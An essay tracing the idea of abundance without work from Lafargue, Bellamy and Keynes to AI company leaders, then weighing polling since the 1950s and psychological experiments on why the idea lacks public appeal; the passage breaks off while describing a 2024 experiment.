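# Abundance without work: why the promise lost public appeal as AI made it plausible

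## The promise of abundance without work, from utopian writing to AI companies

Post-work abundance is a future in which machines do nearly all necessary work and everyone can live well without a job. The wish is ancient. Aristotle remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would need no slaves. Socialist writers of the 1880s turned the idea into a political programme, and the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted it in 1930. Since the early 2020s, the heads of the leading AI companies have described it as a likely result of the technology they are building.

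The promise of abundance without work combines three claims. The production claim is that machines can produce enough for everybody with very little human labour. The distribution claim is that the product reaches everybody, including people who own no machines and earn no wage. The leisure claim is that people live well with the time they get back.

Any one of these claims can fail while the others hold. Machines might produce plenty that only their owners receive, or a government might share the plenty fairly and find its citizens listless. Distribution also depends on property, because output goes first to whoever owns the machines. Everyone else needs either a share in the ownership or a payment out of the owners' income. Most of the older utopian writers chose shared ownership.

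### Socialist utopias, 1880 to 1891

The French socialist Paul Lafargue, Karl Marx's son-in-law, published the most exuberant version in a weekly paper in 1880 (English text in *The Right to Be Lazy and Other Studies*, 1907). To support his claim about production, he compared hand and machine knitting. A good hand knitter made five meshes a minute and a circular knitting machine made 30,000, so each minute of machine work equalled a hundred hours of handwork and could have given the knitter ten days of rest. Instead, factory workers spent twelve hours or more a day beside machines that should have freed them, then starved when the warehouses filled up and the owners closed the factories.

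Lafargue wanted a law forbidding anyone to work more than three hours a day. He expected it to speed up mechanisation, because shorter hours make labour more expensive, which gives employers a reason to buy machines. His example was Manchester, where, by his account, manufacturers adopted the self-acting spinning mule because spinners refused to work the old long hours. Workers would also have to consume what they made, instead of leaving their employers to look for customers in Africa and China. He assumed a communist society but said little about how it would own its machines.

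Lafargue argued mainly against the workers themselves. He began by complaining of "a strange delusion", the love of work, that had taken hold of the labouring classes. He cried shame on the workers of Paris for taking up arms in June 1848 to demand a right to work. In one of the founding texts of the post-work tradition, he thus admitted from the start that the people he wanted to free were asking for jobs.

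In *Looking Backward* (1888), a novel by the American writer Edward Bellamy, a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000. By then the great corporations have merged into one, which the nation has taken over without bloodshed. The nation is the only capitalist and the only employer, and all citizens share the profits. In the novel, abundance comes as much from organisation as from machinery, because Bellamy thought that consolidating capital made it more productive. In return, every citizen serves in an "industrial army" from 21 to 45. People usually live to 85 or 90, so they have 40 or more years of liberty after 24 years of work.

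Bellamy had modest expectations of how people would use those years. His spokesman, Dr Leete, concedes that most people have no scientific, artistic or scholarly interests, and says they spend the time on travel, old friends, hobbies and sport, including yacht races between the trade guilds. Everyone regards work as a duty to finish before real life begins, and looks forward to retiring at 45 as boys once looked forward to turning 21.

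Of the early texts, Bellamy's *Looking Backward* has the clearest evidence of popular appeal. It sold no more than ten thousand copies by the end of 1888, then hundreds of thousands, and readers founded a Nationalist movement to put its plan into effect. Book buyers are not a representative sample of the public, but the book they bought describes a society that abolishes private capital and both guarantees and requires a job for everyone until middle age.

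The designer and socialist William Morris reviewed *Looking Backward* in June 1889 and disliked nearly everything in it except the equality. He pictured a man of 45 having to change all his habits suddenly and by compulsion. His deeper objection was to the idea that machinery would shorten labour at all. He argued that people had always used about as much energy as their circumstances allowed, and that each gain in power over nature had created new desires that used up the gain. More machinery would "just — multiply machinery". He thought the proper aim was to take the pain out of work, so that people did it for pleasure, and to keep the units of administration small enough for each citizen to feel responsible for them.

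The following year, Morris serialised his own utopia, *News from Nowhere*. It describes a society without buying and selling, where improved machines do the work that would be irksome by hand. An old antiquary explains that machines had become good enough to do almost all necessary work, and that many people expected handicraft to vanish. Handicraft came back, but for reasons other than material necessity. Morris accepted the production claim and answered the distribution claim with common property. He rejected the leisure claim in its usual form because he thought that a good life consists largely of good work.

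Oscar Wilde, in *The Soul of Man* (1900; first published 1891), took the opposite view of labour and argued that who benefits from a machine depends on who owns it. In his example, one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred. The five hundred lose their jobs and go hungry, while the owner keeps what the machine produces and has five hundred times what he should. "Were that machine the property of all," Wilde wrote, "every one would benefit by it." He thought leisure was the aim of man, and he wanted machines to mine the coal, clean the streets and run messages on wet days while people made or read beautiful things, or simply looked at the world.

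Wilde also saw a danger that Bellamy had dismissed. If governments came to hold economic as well as political power, Wilde expected "Industrial Tyrannies" and a condition worse than the present one. He wanted the state to be a voluntary association that made and distributed necessities without compelling anyone. Common ownership of the machines would settle who was entitled to the product, but someone would still have to run them, and Wilde did not explain how an association that controlled everyone's food and fuel would stay voluntary.

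### Keynes's forecast and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes's account of abundance did not depend on a revolution. He first presented it in a 1928 talk and published it in October 1930, during a slump, as *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He told readers that the slump hid the real trend. He blamed part of the trouble on "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he called this a temporary phase of maladjustment. He argued that humanity could solve its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years if there were no important wars and no important growth in population.

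Keynes started from compound interest. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year increases by about half in twenty years (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49) and to about 7.2 times its original size in a century (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.24), which he rounded up to seven and a half. He forecast that the standard of life in the advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold by 2030, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

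On that assumption, he expected people to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought they would need the work for contentment rather than output, because "the old Adam" in most people would want something to do.

The growth came, with income per head since 1930 rising between four and five times in Britain and by more in the United States, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in world population. Working hours fell much less. *The Times They Are Not Changin'* (2007), by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, puts the average American worker at roughly 2,300 hours a year in 1929. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, puts the recent figure at about 1,800. In Britain the average has fallen from around 2,250 hours to a little over 1,500. Germans work the least in the OECD, at about 1,340 hours a year. A fifteen-hour week with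 no holidays comes to 780. Nearly a century after the prediction, Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, by the economist Kaushik Basu, described it as "far off the mark".

Part of the explanation is that a society can take a rise in output per hour as goods or as free time, but cannot take the same gain as both, and rich countries have taken most of it as goods. If output per hour grows at 2 per cent a year for a century, it multiplies 7.2 times. If people keep to a 48-hour week, roughly the British industrial norm in 1930, their income also multiplies 7.2 times. If they cut the week to fifteen hours, their income multiplies by 7.2 × 15/48, or about 2.3. To have both the fifteen-hour week and an eightfold income, with the same share of people at work, output per hour would have to rise nearly 26 times, or 3.3 per cent a year for a century.

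Why they did so is disputed. Keynes himself suggested one answer when he divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs might be insatiable, but based his forecast on absolute ones. Several economists in Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection assessing the essay, think he drew the line in the wrong place. Robert Frank, for instance, argues that standards for an ordinary house or car rise with what other people own, so no fixed amount is enough. Morris had made a similar point in 1889.

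Another explanation is that when hourly pay rises, people can afford more leisure, but each hour off also costs them more in lost wages. Economic theory does not settle which effect is stronger. Keynes also reasoned in averages, and households whose pay has grown more slowly than the average have had less income to give up for free time. Some of the free time he predicted did arrive, in forms that weekly working hours don't measure, such as longer schooling, paid holidays and decades of retirement.

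Differences between countries are perhaps the most telling evidence that technology makes a shorter working week possible but doesn't determine whether people get one. Germany and the United States have much the same machines, yet Americans work about 450 hours more a year. Differences in how countries count hours explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Holiday law, union bargaining, taxes and the supply of part-time jobs must explain much of the rest.

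On distribution Keynes was brief, and his order of events is the reverse of Wilde's. Customs that govern the distribution of wealth, however unjust, were useful because they promoted the accumulation of capital. Only when accumulation no longer mattered would people be free to discard them, and for at least another hundred years avarice and usury had to remain "our gods". He expected economic necessity to lift from ever larger groups until its absence was general. He did not say who would own the capital by then. Robert Solow makes the point in *Revisiting Keynes* with the title of his essay, *Whose Grandchildren?*

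Keynes, the most famous prophet of the short working week, confidently predicted abundance but was gloomier about leisure than his reputation suggests. He thought no country and no people could look forward to the age of leisure and abundance "without a dread". The rich were an advance guard who already lived this way, and in his view most of them had failed disastrously to make a life of it.

### From the Triple Revolution to luxury communism

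By the 1960s computers had made the production claim look urgent. On 22 March 1964 a group of American academics, activists, trade unionists and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the student leader Tom Hayden and the Detroit car worker James Boggs. The group, which called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

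The committee argued that an industrial economy distributes purchasing power through wages. Cybernated factories need fewer wage-earners, so they raise potential output while reducing the number of people who can buy it. The result is unused capacity alongside poverty. As evidence, the committee cited output per man-hour, which was rising faster than its historical average, and an unemployment rate that had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade. It estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and lacked it, twice the official count. It also reported that a durable machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.

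The committee therefore demanded that government guarantee every individual and every family "an adequate income as a matter of right", and this demand made the document famous. The income would replace the existing patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief and carry no duty to work. For the transition, the committee also proposed public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, a hundred thousand extra teachers a year, an excess profits tax, and licensing powers to control the speed of automation. Planning bodies under democratic control would direct the whole program.

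The Ad Hoc Committee relied on taxes, transfers and planning, and left ownership of the machines unchanged apart from a public power system and a union voice in how pension funds invest. Two socialist critics, writing in Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), accepted the committee's diagnosis but rejected its remedy. They argued that the contradiction between tying income to employment and raising productivity by eliminating jobs was inherent in capitalism and could not be resolved within it.

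The committee also misdiagnosed the economy, mistaking a slack labour market for the end of work. American unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent by 1969, and the economy kept creating jobs for another half century. The production claim could still prove true, but this error explains why later readers distrust predictions with dates attached.

In the memorandum, the committee also disagreed with the people it spoke for. Seven months earlier, marchers in the March on Washington had demanded freedom and jobs. The committee told the civil rights movement that promises of jobs were "a cruel and dangerous hoax", because the tradition of work and income that Black Americans were trying to enter was disappearing for white workers too. Like Lafargue, the committee told people who demanded work that they should want something else.

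In 1965 Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist, wrote *Towards a Liberatory Technology*. He thought the deep pessimism about technology then in fashion was often as simplistic as the old optimism. He asked what modern machines could do for freedom, materially and spiritually, and how people could use them without upsetting the balance of nature. Bookchin argued that an economy of scarcity had limited what earlier revolutionaries could imagine freedom to be, and that abundance would widen it, but only under certain conditions. According to *Father of Social Ecology and Anarcho-Communalism*, an account of his thought, Bookchin used "post-scarcity" to mean a society that not only has plenty of goods but is also free, ecological and rational. That definition makes the claims about distribution and leisure part of abundance itself, so a rich country with a few owners and many dependants would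 not qualify.

The tradition revived after the financial crisis of 2008. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams made four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no duty to work) and a weaker work ethic. They want to move beyond capitalism, but none of the four demands concerns ownership of the machines. They count on the basic income to shift power to workers, who could refuse bad wages if they didn't need a wage to live. With the fourth demand, they concede the old difficulty that people are deeply attached to work, and they treat this attachment as something a political movement has to undo.

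In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Aaron Bastani argued that solar power, automation, asteroid mining, gene editing and synthetic food would push the cost of necessities towards zero, and that private owners would respond by creating artificial scarcity to protect their prices. He distrusted basic income because a cash payment leaves the market and its owners in place. He preferred free public services in housing, transport, health, education and information, along with worker-owned firms and publicly directed finance.

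### What AI leaders have promised

Few people since 1964 have been as confident as the heads of AI companies that machines can produce abundance without human work, and the companies have better machines to point to. Their leaders give much less detail about how that abundance would be distributed. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that a point would come where "no job is needed". People would have a "universal high income", which he said would be better than a basic income. He used the phrase again at a technology fair in Paris in May 2024, where he compared a job to a hobby. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he said he expected work to be optional within ten to twenty years, like growing vegetables when one could buy them at the shop.

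On those occasions Musk described the high income as a result of plenty, since everyone will have goods once robots make them in enormous quantities. Wilde's machine also produced enough for five hundred men, yet they went hungry. Very cheap goods would help people with some money, but people with no wage and no capital would still need an income, and someone would have to pay for a high income for everyone.

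Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has spoken of "radical abundance" through cures for disease and cheap clean energy. In an interview with the *Guardian* in August 2025, he acknowledged that the gains would need to be distributed fairly and called this "more of a political question". A laboratory cannot legislate, but this means Hassabis vouches for only one of the three claims, that AI will produce abundance, and leaves another, that it will be shared fairly, to governments.

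Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the difficulty in more detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expected people to keep earning for a while by doing whatever AI did relatively badly, but thought that in the long run AI would become so capable and so cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He said a large basic income might be part of the answer, though he suspected only a small part, and he did not know what the rest would be. He was more hopeful than Keynes about leisure. People already enjoy many things without being anywhere near the best in the world at them, so he saw no reason why an activity should lose its meaning because a machine does it better.

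Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "whole classes of jobs" would go, and that the world would grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they had never been able to afford. He did not say which policy he preferred. *Moore's Law for Everything* (March 2021) had proposed a specific one, which is the main exception to the pattern because it moves property as well as money. Large companies would pay a tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in their own shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of private land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and stock, which Altman thought could reach about $13,500 within a decade.

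Altman wanted everyone to share in capitalism "as an equity owner", an aim Bellamy's readers might have recognised, but his means are far milder. Bellamy's nation owns everything before anyone retires at 45. Under Altman's tax, if a company handed over 2.5 per cent of its shares every year and bought none back, a little over a fifth of it would change hands in ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). The existing shareholders would still hold most of the company and would presumably still control it.

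## What polls have shown since the 1950s

Asking why post-work abundance lost its appeal assumes that it once had some. That assumption conflates three claims: that writers lost their enthusiasm for such a future, that the public lost its enthusiasm, and that the public never had much. Books and manifestos can settle the first. The best evidence on the other two is polling, supplemented by what workers went on strike for and what they gave up in bargaining.

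Pollsters have rarely asked about post-work abundance itself. In the 1950s they asked Americans about a four-day week, in 2017 about robots doing human jobs, and in the 2020s mostly about AI in general. A person could welcome one of these and dread another, so the answers don't form a single trend.

### The four-day week in the 1950s

In the best-known of the early polls, Gallup asked Americans about a four-day working week and found 61% against, 31% in favour and 8% with no opinion. According to Time, farmers were the most opposed occupational group, with 76% against. Manual workers were the most supportive, but only 39% of them were in favour.

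Gallup probably asked the question between the autumn of 1956 and September 1957. Vice President Richard Nixon had brought the four-day week into national politics by predicting it during the 1956 election campaign. In September 1957, *Parade* magazine printed the same Gallup figures as *Time*, with 54% of men and 67% of women opposed. The blogger Sandwichman (2009) has reproduced the *Parade* article.

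According to *Parade*, most people opposed the four-day week even at the same pay, so fear of a smaller pay packet doesn't explain the result. Five days' pay for four days' work is a 25 per cent rise in hourly pay, taken entirely as free time. Trendex, another polling firm, asked union members to choose between four days at their present pay and five days at higher pay, and most chose the higher pay.

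Trendex also found more interest in leisure than Gallup had. Of the union members it surveyed, 47% favoured a five-day week, nearly 30% wanted four days immediately, and another 14% wanted four days eventually. In total, about 44% supported a four-day week, almost as many as favoured five days, though much of that support seems to have disappeared once a raise was on offer.

Both magazines joked that women voted no to keep their husbands from getting underfoot. *Parade* also mentioned, in brackets, the more likely reason that the women's own working week would not get shorter. Most American women had no paid job in 1957, and they would have just as much cooking to do on a husband's day off.

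Some men doubted that they would enjoy the extra time off. One machinist told Trendex, "I'd have another day at home with nothing to do." The title of a Science News item from that August, *Most Men Like Their Jobs and Want to Work If Rich* (1957), suggests a similar attitude. But the economist Eli Ginzberg, who had studied cinema projectionists who already worked four days a week, told *Parade* that time "did not hang heavy on their hands". They helped their wives, did odd jobs and watched ball games, much as other men did on a two-day weekend.

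Gallup's 61% is weak evidence about what people would want if nobody had to choose between a day off and a new refrigerator. People in 1957 were weighing a free day against things they still wanted to buy, and economists quoted in *Parade* told them they could double their standard of living in 25 years by keeping to a five-day week. Keynes had forecast what people would do once they had enough, and Gallup's respondents evidently didn't think they had reached that point. Their answers are better evidence that the public of the 1950s was not impatient for leisure.

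KSL's *Most people would love a 4-day workweek* reports a more recent survey by Gallup and Bentley University, in which 77% of American workers thought that working 40 hours over four days would be good for their well-being. That schedule offers no extra leisure in total, so the result does not show a reversal since the 1950s. When the polling firm Ipsos asked about giving up money, the answer was the same as in the 1950s, as reported in its *Most Americans back four-day work week but won’t take a pay cut*.

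### What workers fought for

National polls began in the 1930s, too late to measure opinion during the period when Americans fought hardest for shorter hours. In the 1880s, demonstrators sang for eight hours of work, eight of rest and "eight hours for what we will", according to a history of the demand in The Intercept (2023). Chicago police killed several strikers at the McCormick reaper works during that campaign. Unions kept fighting, with only intermittent success, until the Depression, and in 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a federal limit on hours.

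The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt thinks this movement expressed something close to the leisure claim. In a book that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed, he treats shorter hours as a practical way for workers to reach the traditional American dream, a freedom beyond economic struggle. He gives a political explanation for the loss of that dream in *Work without end*, where he writes that business saw shorter hours as a threat to growth and persuaded workers that more work would bring more tangible rewards. When a bill for a thirty-hour week came before Congress in the Depression, Franklin Roosevelt and his advisers chose to create more work instead, and campaigned for a right to a full-time job.

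If Hunnicutt is right, the public had already changed its mind by the time Gallup polled it, and the claim that ordinary people never wanted this future is false for the years before about 1940. The song is a reason for some caution, because its singers wanted less work at a living wage but still set aside a third of the day for their jobs. Their demand was much closer to Lafargue's three-hour day than to a world in which nobody's work is needed.

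By the 1950s the unions themselves disagreed about shorter hours. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, campaigned for thirty hours' work at forty hours' pay. According to The American Interest, Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, doubted that Americans were ready to use leisure "intelligently" and preferred to bargain for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace men with machines. Yet in April 1957 he told his union's convention that it would demand a shorter week with higher take-home pay, leading to a four-day week for all of industry. Time's *Productivity* doubted that the country produced enough to support this goal. An editorial in The Harvard Crimson expected the demand to provoke resentment among the majority who worked five days or more. Ford's chief negotiator called it a smokescreen for getting overtime pay to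 start earlier.

Accounts differ on how much the members wanted a thirty-hour week. In *Labor's Time* (2004), Jonathan Cutler argues that it had mass support among car workers and that Reuther took it up only to head off his rivals. Parker, in *Shorter Hours Now!*, a review of Cutler's book, accepts much of this account of Reuther but suspects that the members' support was weak. Many worked all the overtime they could get, often at time and a half or double pay, and some gave up their holidays for more money.

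Parker's best evidence is an experiment the union ran later. From 1977 its contracts gave each worker a few extra paid days off a year, on staggered dates. Workers couldn't choose the dates or take pay instead. The leaders hoped to add days in each contract until they reached a four-day week. Workers never quite got used to a free Tuesday when their friends were at the plant, and skilled workers resented losing the chance to earn. When the industry slumped in the early 1980s, the union gave up these days among its first concessions, because its leaders judged, apparently correctly, that members would mind this less than a pay cut. Parker's doubts about the members are more persuasive than the same doubts from Ford, because he wants shorter hours and thinks the union could have won them in the 1950s.

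American workers won a great deal of free time in this period, in a form that a question about the working week doesn't measure. Cobble (2015), in *The Future of Work*, describes how unions turned after the 1930s from the shorter day to a shorter year and a shorter working life. They bargained for paid vacations, holidays and retirement, which Reuther called "lumps of leisure". So it is too strong to claim that the public never had much enthusiasm for leisure, though the claim is much easier to defend if it is about a life without jobs, which hardly any of these workers were asking for.

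### The writers who changed their minds

The loss of enthusiasm among writers is easy to document, at least for one generation. In the early 1960s the sociologist David Riesman was so worried about the growth of free time that he proposed a federal Office of Recreation. Time magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would produce enough to make everyone in the United States in effect "independently wealthy". As late as 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were outlining nine versions of a four-day week and predicting that 70 or 80 per cent of people would become gentlemen, devoted to sport, chess, languages and philosophy.

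The American Interest describes how quickly this mood passed. In 1966, a national commission set up by President Johnson wrote of the idea that automation was about to transform the economy, "We dissent from this view." It had surveyed the 36 largest industries and thought 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next ten years. Unemployment had also fallen by then. Students at Berkeley turned the computer punch card into a symbol of regimentation. By 1972, when the Club of Rome published *The Limits to Growth*, many intellectuals saw abundance itself as a threat to the planet.

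Nothing suggests that the public went through the same cycle. Gallup found 61% opposed to the four-day week a few years before the writers' optimism peaked. In 1968, just after that peak, 55% of Americans said scientific research was changing the world too fast. When HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans the same question at the end of 2018, 41% agreed.

The two figures are only roughly comparable, but at face value they show the public growing more relaxed about change over fifty years, the opposite of the decline that the usual story requires. The comparison is rough partly because YouGov questioned members of an online panel who had signed up to take surveys, which was impossible in 1968. Also, people asked about "scientific research" in 1968 could have thought of nuclear weapons, heart transplants or the moon programme as readily as automatic factories.

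### Pew's robot scenario, 2017

Before the current wave of AI, the fullest poll on machines replacing human work came from the American Pew Research Center, which questioned 4,135 adults in May 2017. Respondents read that machines had so far done mostly routine tasks, but that robots and computers with advanced capabilities might in future do most of the jobs that humans do today (Smith and Anderson, 2017, *Automation in Everyday Life*). Of those polled, 77% thought this at least somewhat realistic, including 20% who thought it extremely realistic.

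Of all respondents, 72% were worried about the idea and 33% were enthusiastic. These add up to more than 100% because Pew asked about the two feelings separately and some people had both. Only 6% of all respondents were "very" enthusiastic, while 25% were "very" worried. People who had heard a lot about the idea were more enthusiastic than others (47%) and no less worried (76%). The overlap was largest in this group, where at least 23% must have had both feelings.

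Respondents' expectations help to explain the worry. If machines could do many human jobs, 76% thought economic inequality would become much worse, and 75% thought the economy was unlikely to create many new, better-paid jobs. On leisure, 64% expected people to have a hard time finding things to do with their lives. Pew also asked about something very close to the utopian promise, whether people would be able to focus less on work and more on what really mattered to them, and a majority called it unlikely.

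Of the remedies Smith and Anderson asked about, the most popular was restricting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. It had the support of 85%, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. A guaranteed income had 60% support, and a national service scheme that would pay people for tasks machines could do more cheaply had 58%. Both divided the parties sharply. People also favored limiting how many jobs a business could automate, even where the machines were better and cheaper, by 58% to 41%. Such limits had the support of 70% of those who had gone no further than high school, compared with 41% of those with a four-year degree.

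Only 6% of respondents said they had ever lost a job, pay or hours to automation, and only 30% of workers thought it likely that machines would do their own job within their lifetime. The 6% saw more jobs at risk than other people did, but were also around three times as likely to be very enthusiastic about the prospect of automation.

Pew's survey is strong evidence that Americans disliked the idea of machines doing their jobs some years before chatbots arrived. It is weaker evidence that they opposed post-work abundance, because the scenario described machines doing the work but not who would get what they produced. Respondents had to fill in that part themselves, and most assumed more inequality. Their answers therefore don't show whether they disliked the idea of life without work or suspected that they would have to live it without money.

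### From automation to AI, 2018 to 2026

A year after Pew's survey, people seemed to feel better about automation. Ipsos' *Americans Getting Less Concerned, More Upbeat About Automation* (2018) compares polls of about 3,000 adults each from the summers of 2017 and 2018. The share of workers who worried about losing their job to automation fell by nine points to 26%, and the share who expected machines to do their job within 20 years fell by eight points to 32%. Among all adults, concern about job destruction fell by seven points to 49%. The change was greatest among people over 65, few of whom had jobs.

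Ipsos asked the same questions in the same way both times, which makes this one of the better comparisons on record. Its weakness is that Ipsos drew its respondents from online panels and other web sources, not at random from the population, and then adjusted the results to match the census. Ipsos puts the uncertainty of the 2018 poll at about 3.5 points either way. If the 2017 poll was equally uncertain, a change between them needs to be about five points before it means much (3.5 × √2 ≈ 4.9). The falls of seven to nine points are probably large enough, although the workers were a smaller group and their figures are less certain. Two polls a year apart are also hardly enough to establish a trend.

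Poll results on this question depend heavily on the pollster. In May 2017, Pew found that 30% of workers thought machines were likely to do their job within their lifetime. Some weeks later, Ipsos found that 40% expected this within 20 years. Ipsos should have found the lower figure, because 20 years is the shorter period for most workers. Differences in wording, sampling or both shifted the result by at least ten points in one summer, more than it changed in the following year.

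Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an April 2025 telephone poll of 1,562 adults, in which 44% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day life and 38% thought it would do more good than harm. Views differed sharply by income, with 59% of people in households on less than $50,000 a year expecting more harm and 60% of those in households on more than $200,000 expecting more good. Although 56% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, only 21% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, about the same as in May 2023.

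Polls from late 2026 showed more negative views of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September poll for *The Economist*, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covered a poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. While 17% said "extremely bad", only 2% said "extremely good". Some 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 54% saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality.

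The share of people hostile to AI was 44% in the Quinnipiac poll and 57% in the ABC poll eighteen months later, but much of that difference comes from the way the pollsters asked. Quinnipiac used live telephone interviewers, and 18% of its respondents gave no opinion. ABC used an online panel, where almost everybody picked a side. Among people who gave an opinion, the negative share was 54% in the Quinnipiac poll (44 ÷ 82) and 58% in the ABC poll (57 ÷ 99).

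Even that small gap compares answers to different questions, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives and the 57% is about society. ABC News also reports whether people thought AI was good or bad for them personally, which is closer to Quinnipiac's question. They split 50% good to 49% bad, slightly more favourable than Quinnipiac's result, so the same two polls could also be used to argue that Americans had warmed to AI.

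Comparing the 2017 and 2026 polls can mislead in the same way. In 2017, Pew found that 76% expected much worse inequality, but its respondents were imagining a world in which machines already did many human jobs. In 2026, ABC News found that 54% saw a high risk of it, but its respondents were judging the growth of AI, and some of them presumably doubted that it would go so far.

The most reliable comparisons come from one pollster repeating one question, and since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2025, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 10%. This is the best support for the claim that the public lost its enthusiasm, although enthusiasm was already low before ChatGPT existed. The question is also about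 AI in daily life rather than living without work, on which nobody has a comparable series.

The age gap in attitudes appears to have reversed. In 2018 Ipsos found people under 35 the most optimistic about nearly every aspect of automation. In October 2026 adults under 30 were the most negative about AI, with 65% calling it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This isn't proof of a reversal, because the subject changed from automation to AI. But differences between groups within a poll are less sensitive to wording than its headline figures, and a difference in interview method would not easily explain why the young went from most optimistic to most negative.

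### Other countries

Almost all of this evidence is American, and Americans are among the more worried about AI. When Pew asked its question about AI in daily life in 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. In nearly every country, few people were more excited than concerned, with a median of 16% across the 25. The share who felt about equally concerned and excited varied most between countries.

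Translation and local habits of answering explain some of the spread between countries, but probably not a gap as large as that between a half and a sixth. Less exposure to automation does not explain the Korean answers either, since South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country.

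## Whether the prospect coming closer changes what people want

South Korea doesn't fit well with one popular explanation of why post-work abundance has so little appeal, that people admire such a future from a distance but like it less as it gets closer. According to this explanation, they shift from judging the future by its ideals to judging it by its drawbacks, the transition to it and who will be in charge. A reader of *Looking Backward* in 1888 could ask whether the Boston of 2000 would be a good place to live, and leave the practical details to later generations. A 40-year-old accountant who hears Elon Musk say that work will be optional within ten to twenty years may wonder how to pay the mortgage if machines take over the work before there is another source of income.

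If the promise lost appeal because it came closer, people should want a future without work less when they hear that machines will take over sooner or see better evidence that machines can do the work. Several teams have run similar experiments since 2023, but none offered people a good life without work at different dates and asked how much they wanted it, so each experiment tests only part of the explanation.

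### Construal level theory and its replication

The psychological version of the explanation comes from construal level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed from the late 1990s. In this theory, an event is psychologically distant if it is far off in time or space, happens to somebody unlike oneself, or is unlikely. The more distant the event, the more people think about its purpose and the less about the steps involved. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. People think about celebrating the couple's love a year ahead, but about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel the day before. The theory would predict that people think about freedom if they expect life without work in 2100, and about redundancy pay if they expect it in 2030.

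Hundreds of published experiments tested the theory, and a 2015 review that pooled many of them found a medium-sized effect. But the median experiment on how distance affects abstract thinking had only 70 participants. Calderon and colleagues organised a much larger test, in which 78 laboratories ran four experiments on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions.

A replication of an experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998 tested the effect of distance in time. Participants imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each, one giving its purpose and the other its method. For making a list, the choices were "getting organised" and "writing things down". People who imagined next year chose the purpose 9.41 times on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose it 9.09 times. The difference is about 0.08 of a standard deviation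 (0.32 ÷ 4), compared with 0.92 in the original experiment.

The experiment on likelihood is the most relevant to the claim about plausibility, because the theory treats unlikely events as distant ones. Participants imagined helping a friend move house, which would happen only if the friend got a new job. Some read that the chance of this was 95%, and others read that it was 5%. Across nine actions, participants chose the purpose an average of 4.53 times when the move was likely and 4.62 times when it was unlikely, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

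The study methods are unlikely to explain these results. In separate checks, people felt that next year was much further away than tomorrow, and scores on the same questionnaire change a lot when researchers tell people to think abstractly. However, the questionnaire measures only one kind of abstraction, the participants were young (mean age under 22), and a year is short compared with the decades in many AI forecasts. Still, the theory now has too little support to serve as the only explanation.

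People may have more ordinary reasons to judge a near future by its drawbacks. A worker who is 50 today will probably have retired by 2060, and so has little to fear from a machine that arrives then. Experiments about AI itself are therefore a better guide than experiments in which people make lists.

### The same AI at different dates

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the most direct test of whether a nearer prospect changes people's views, with 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. In each forecast, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers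 and nurses. Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

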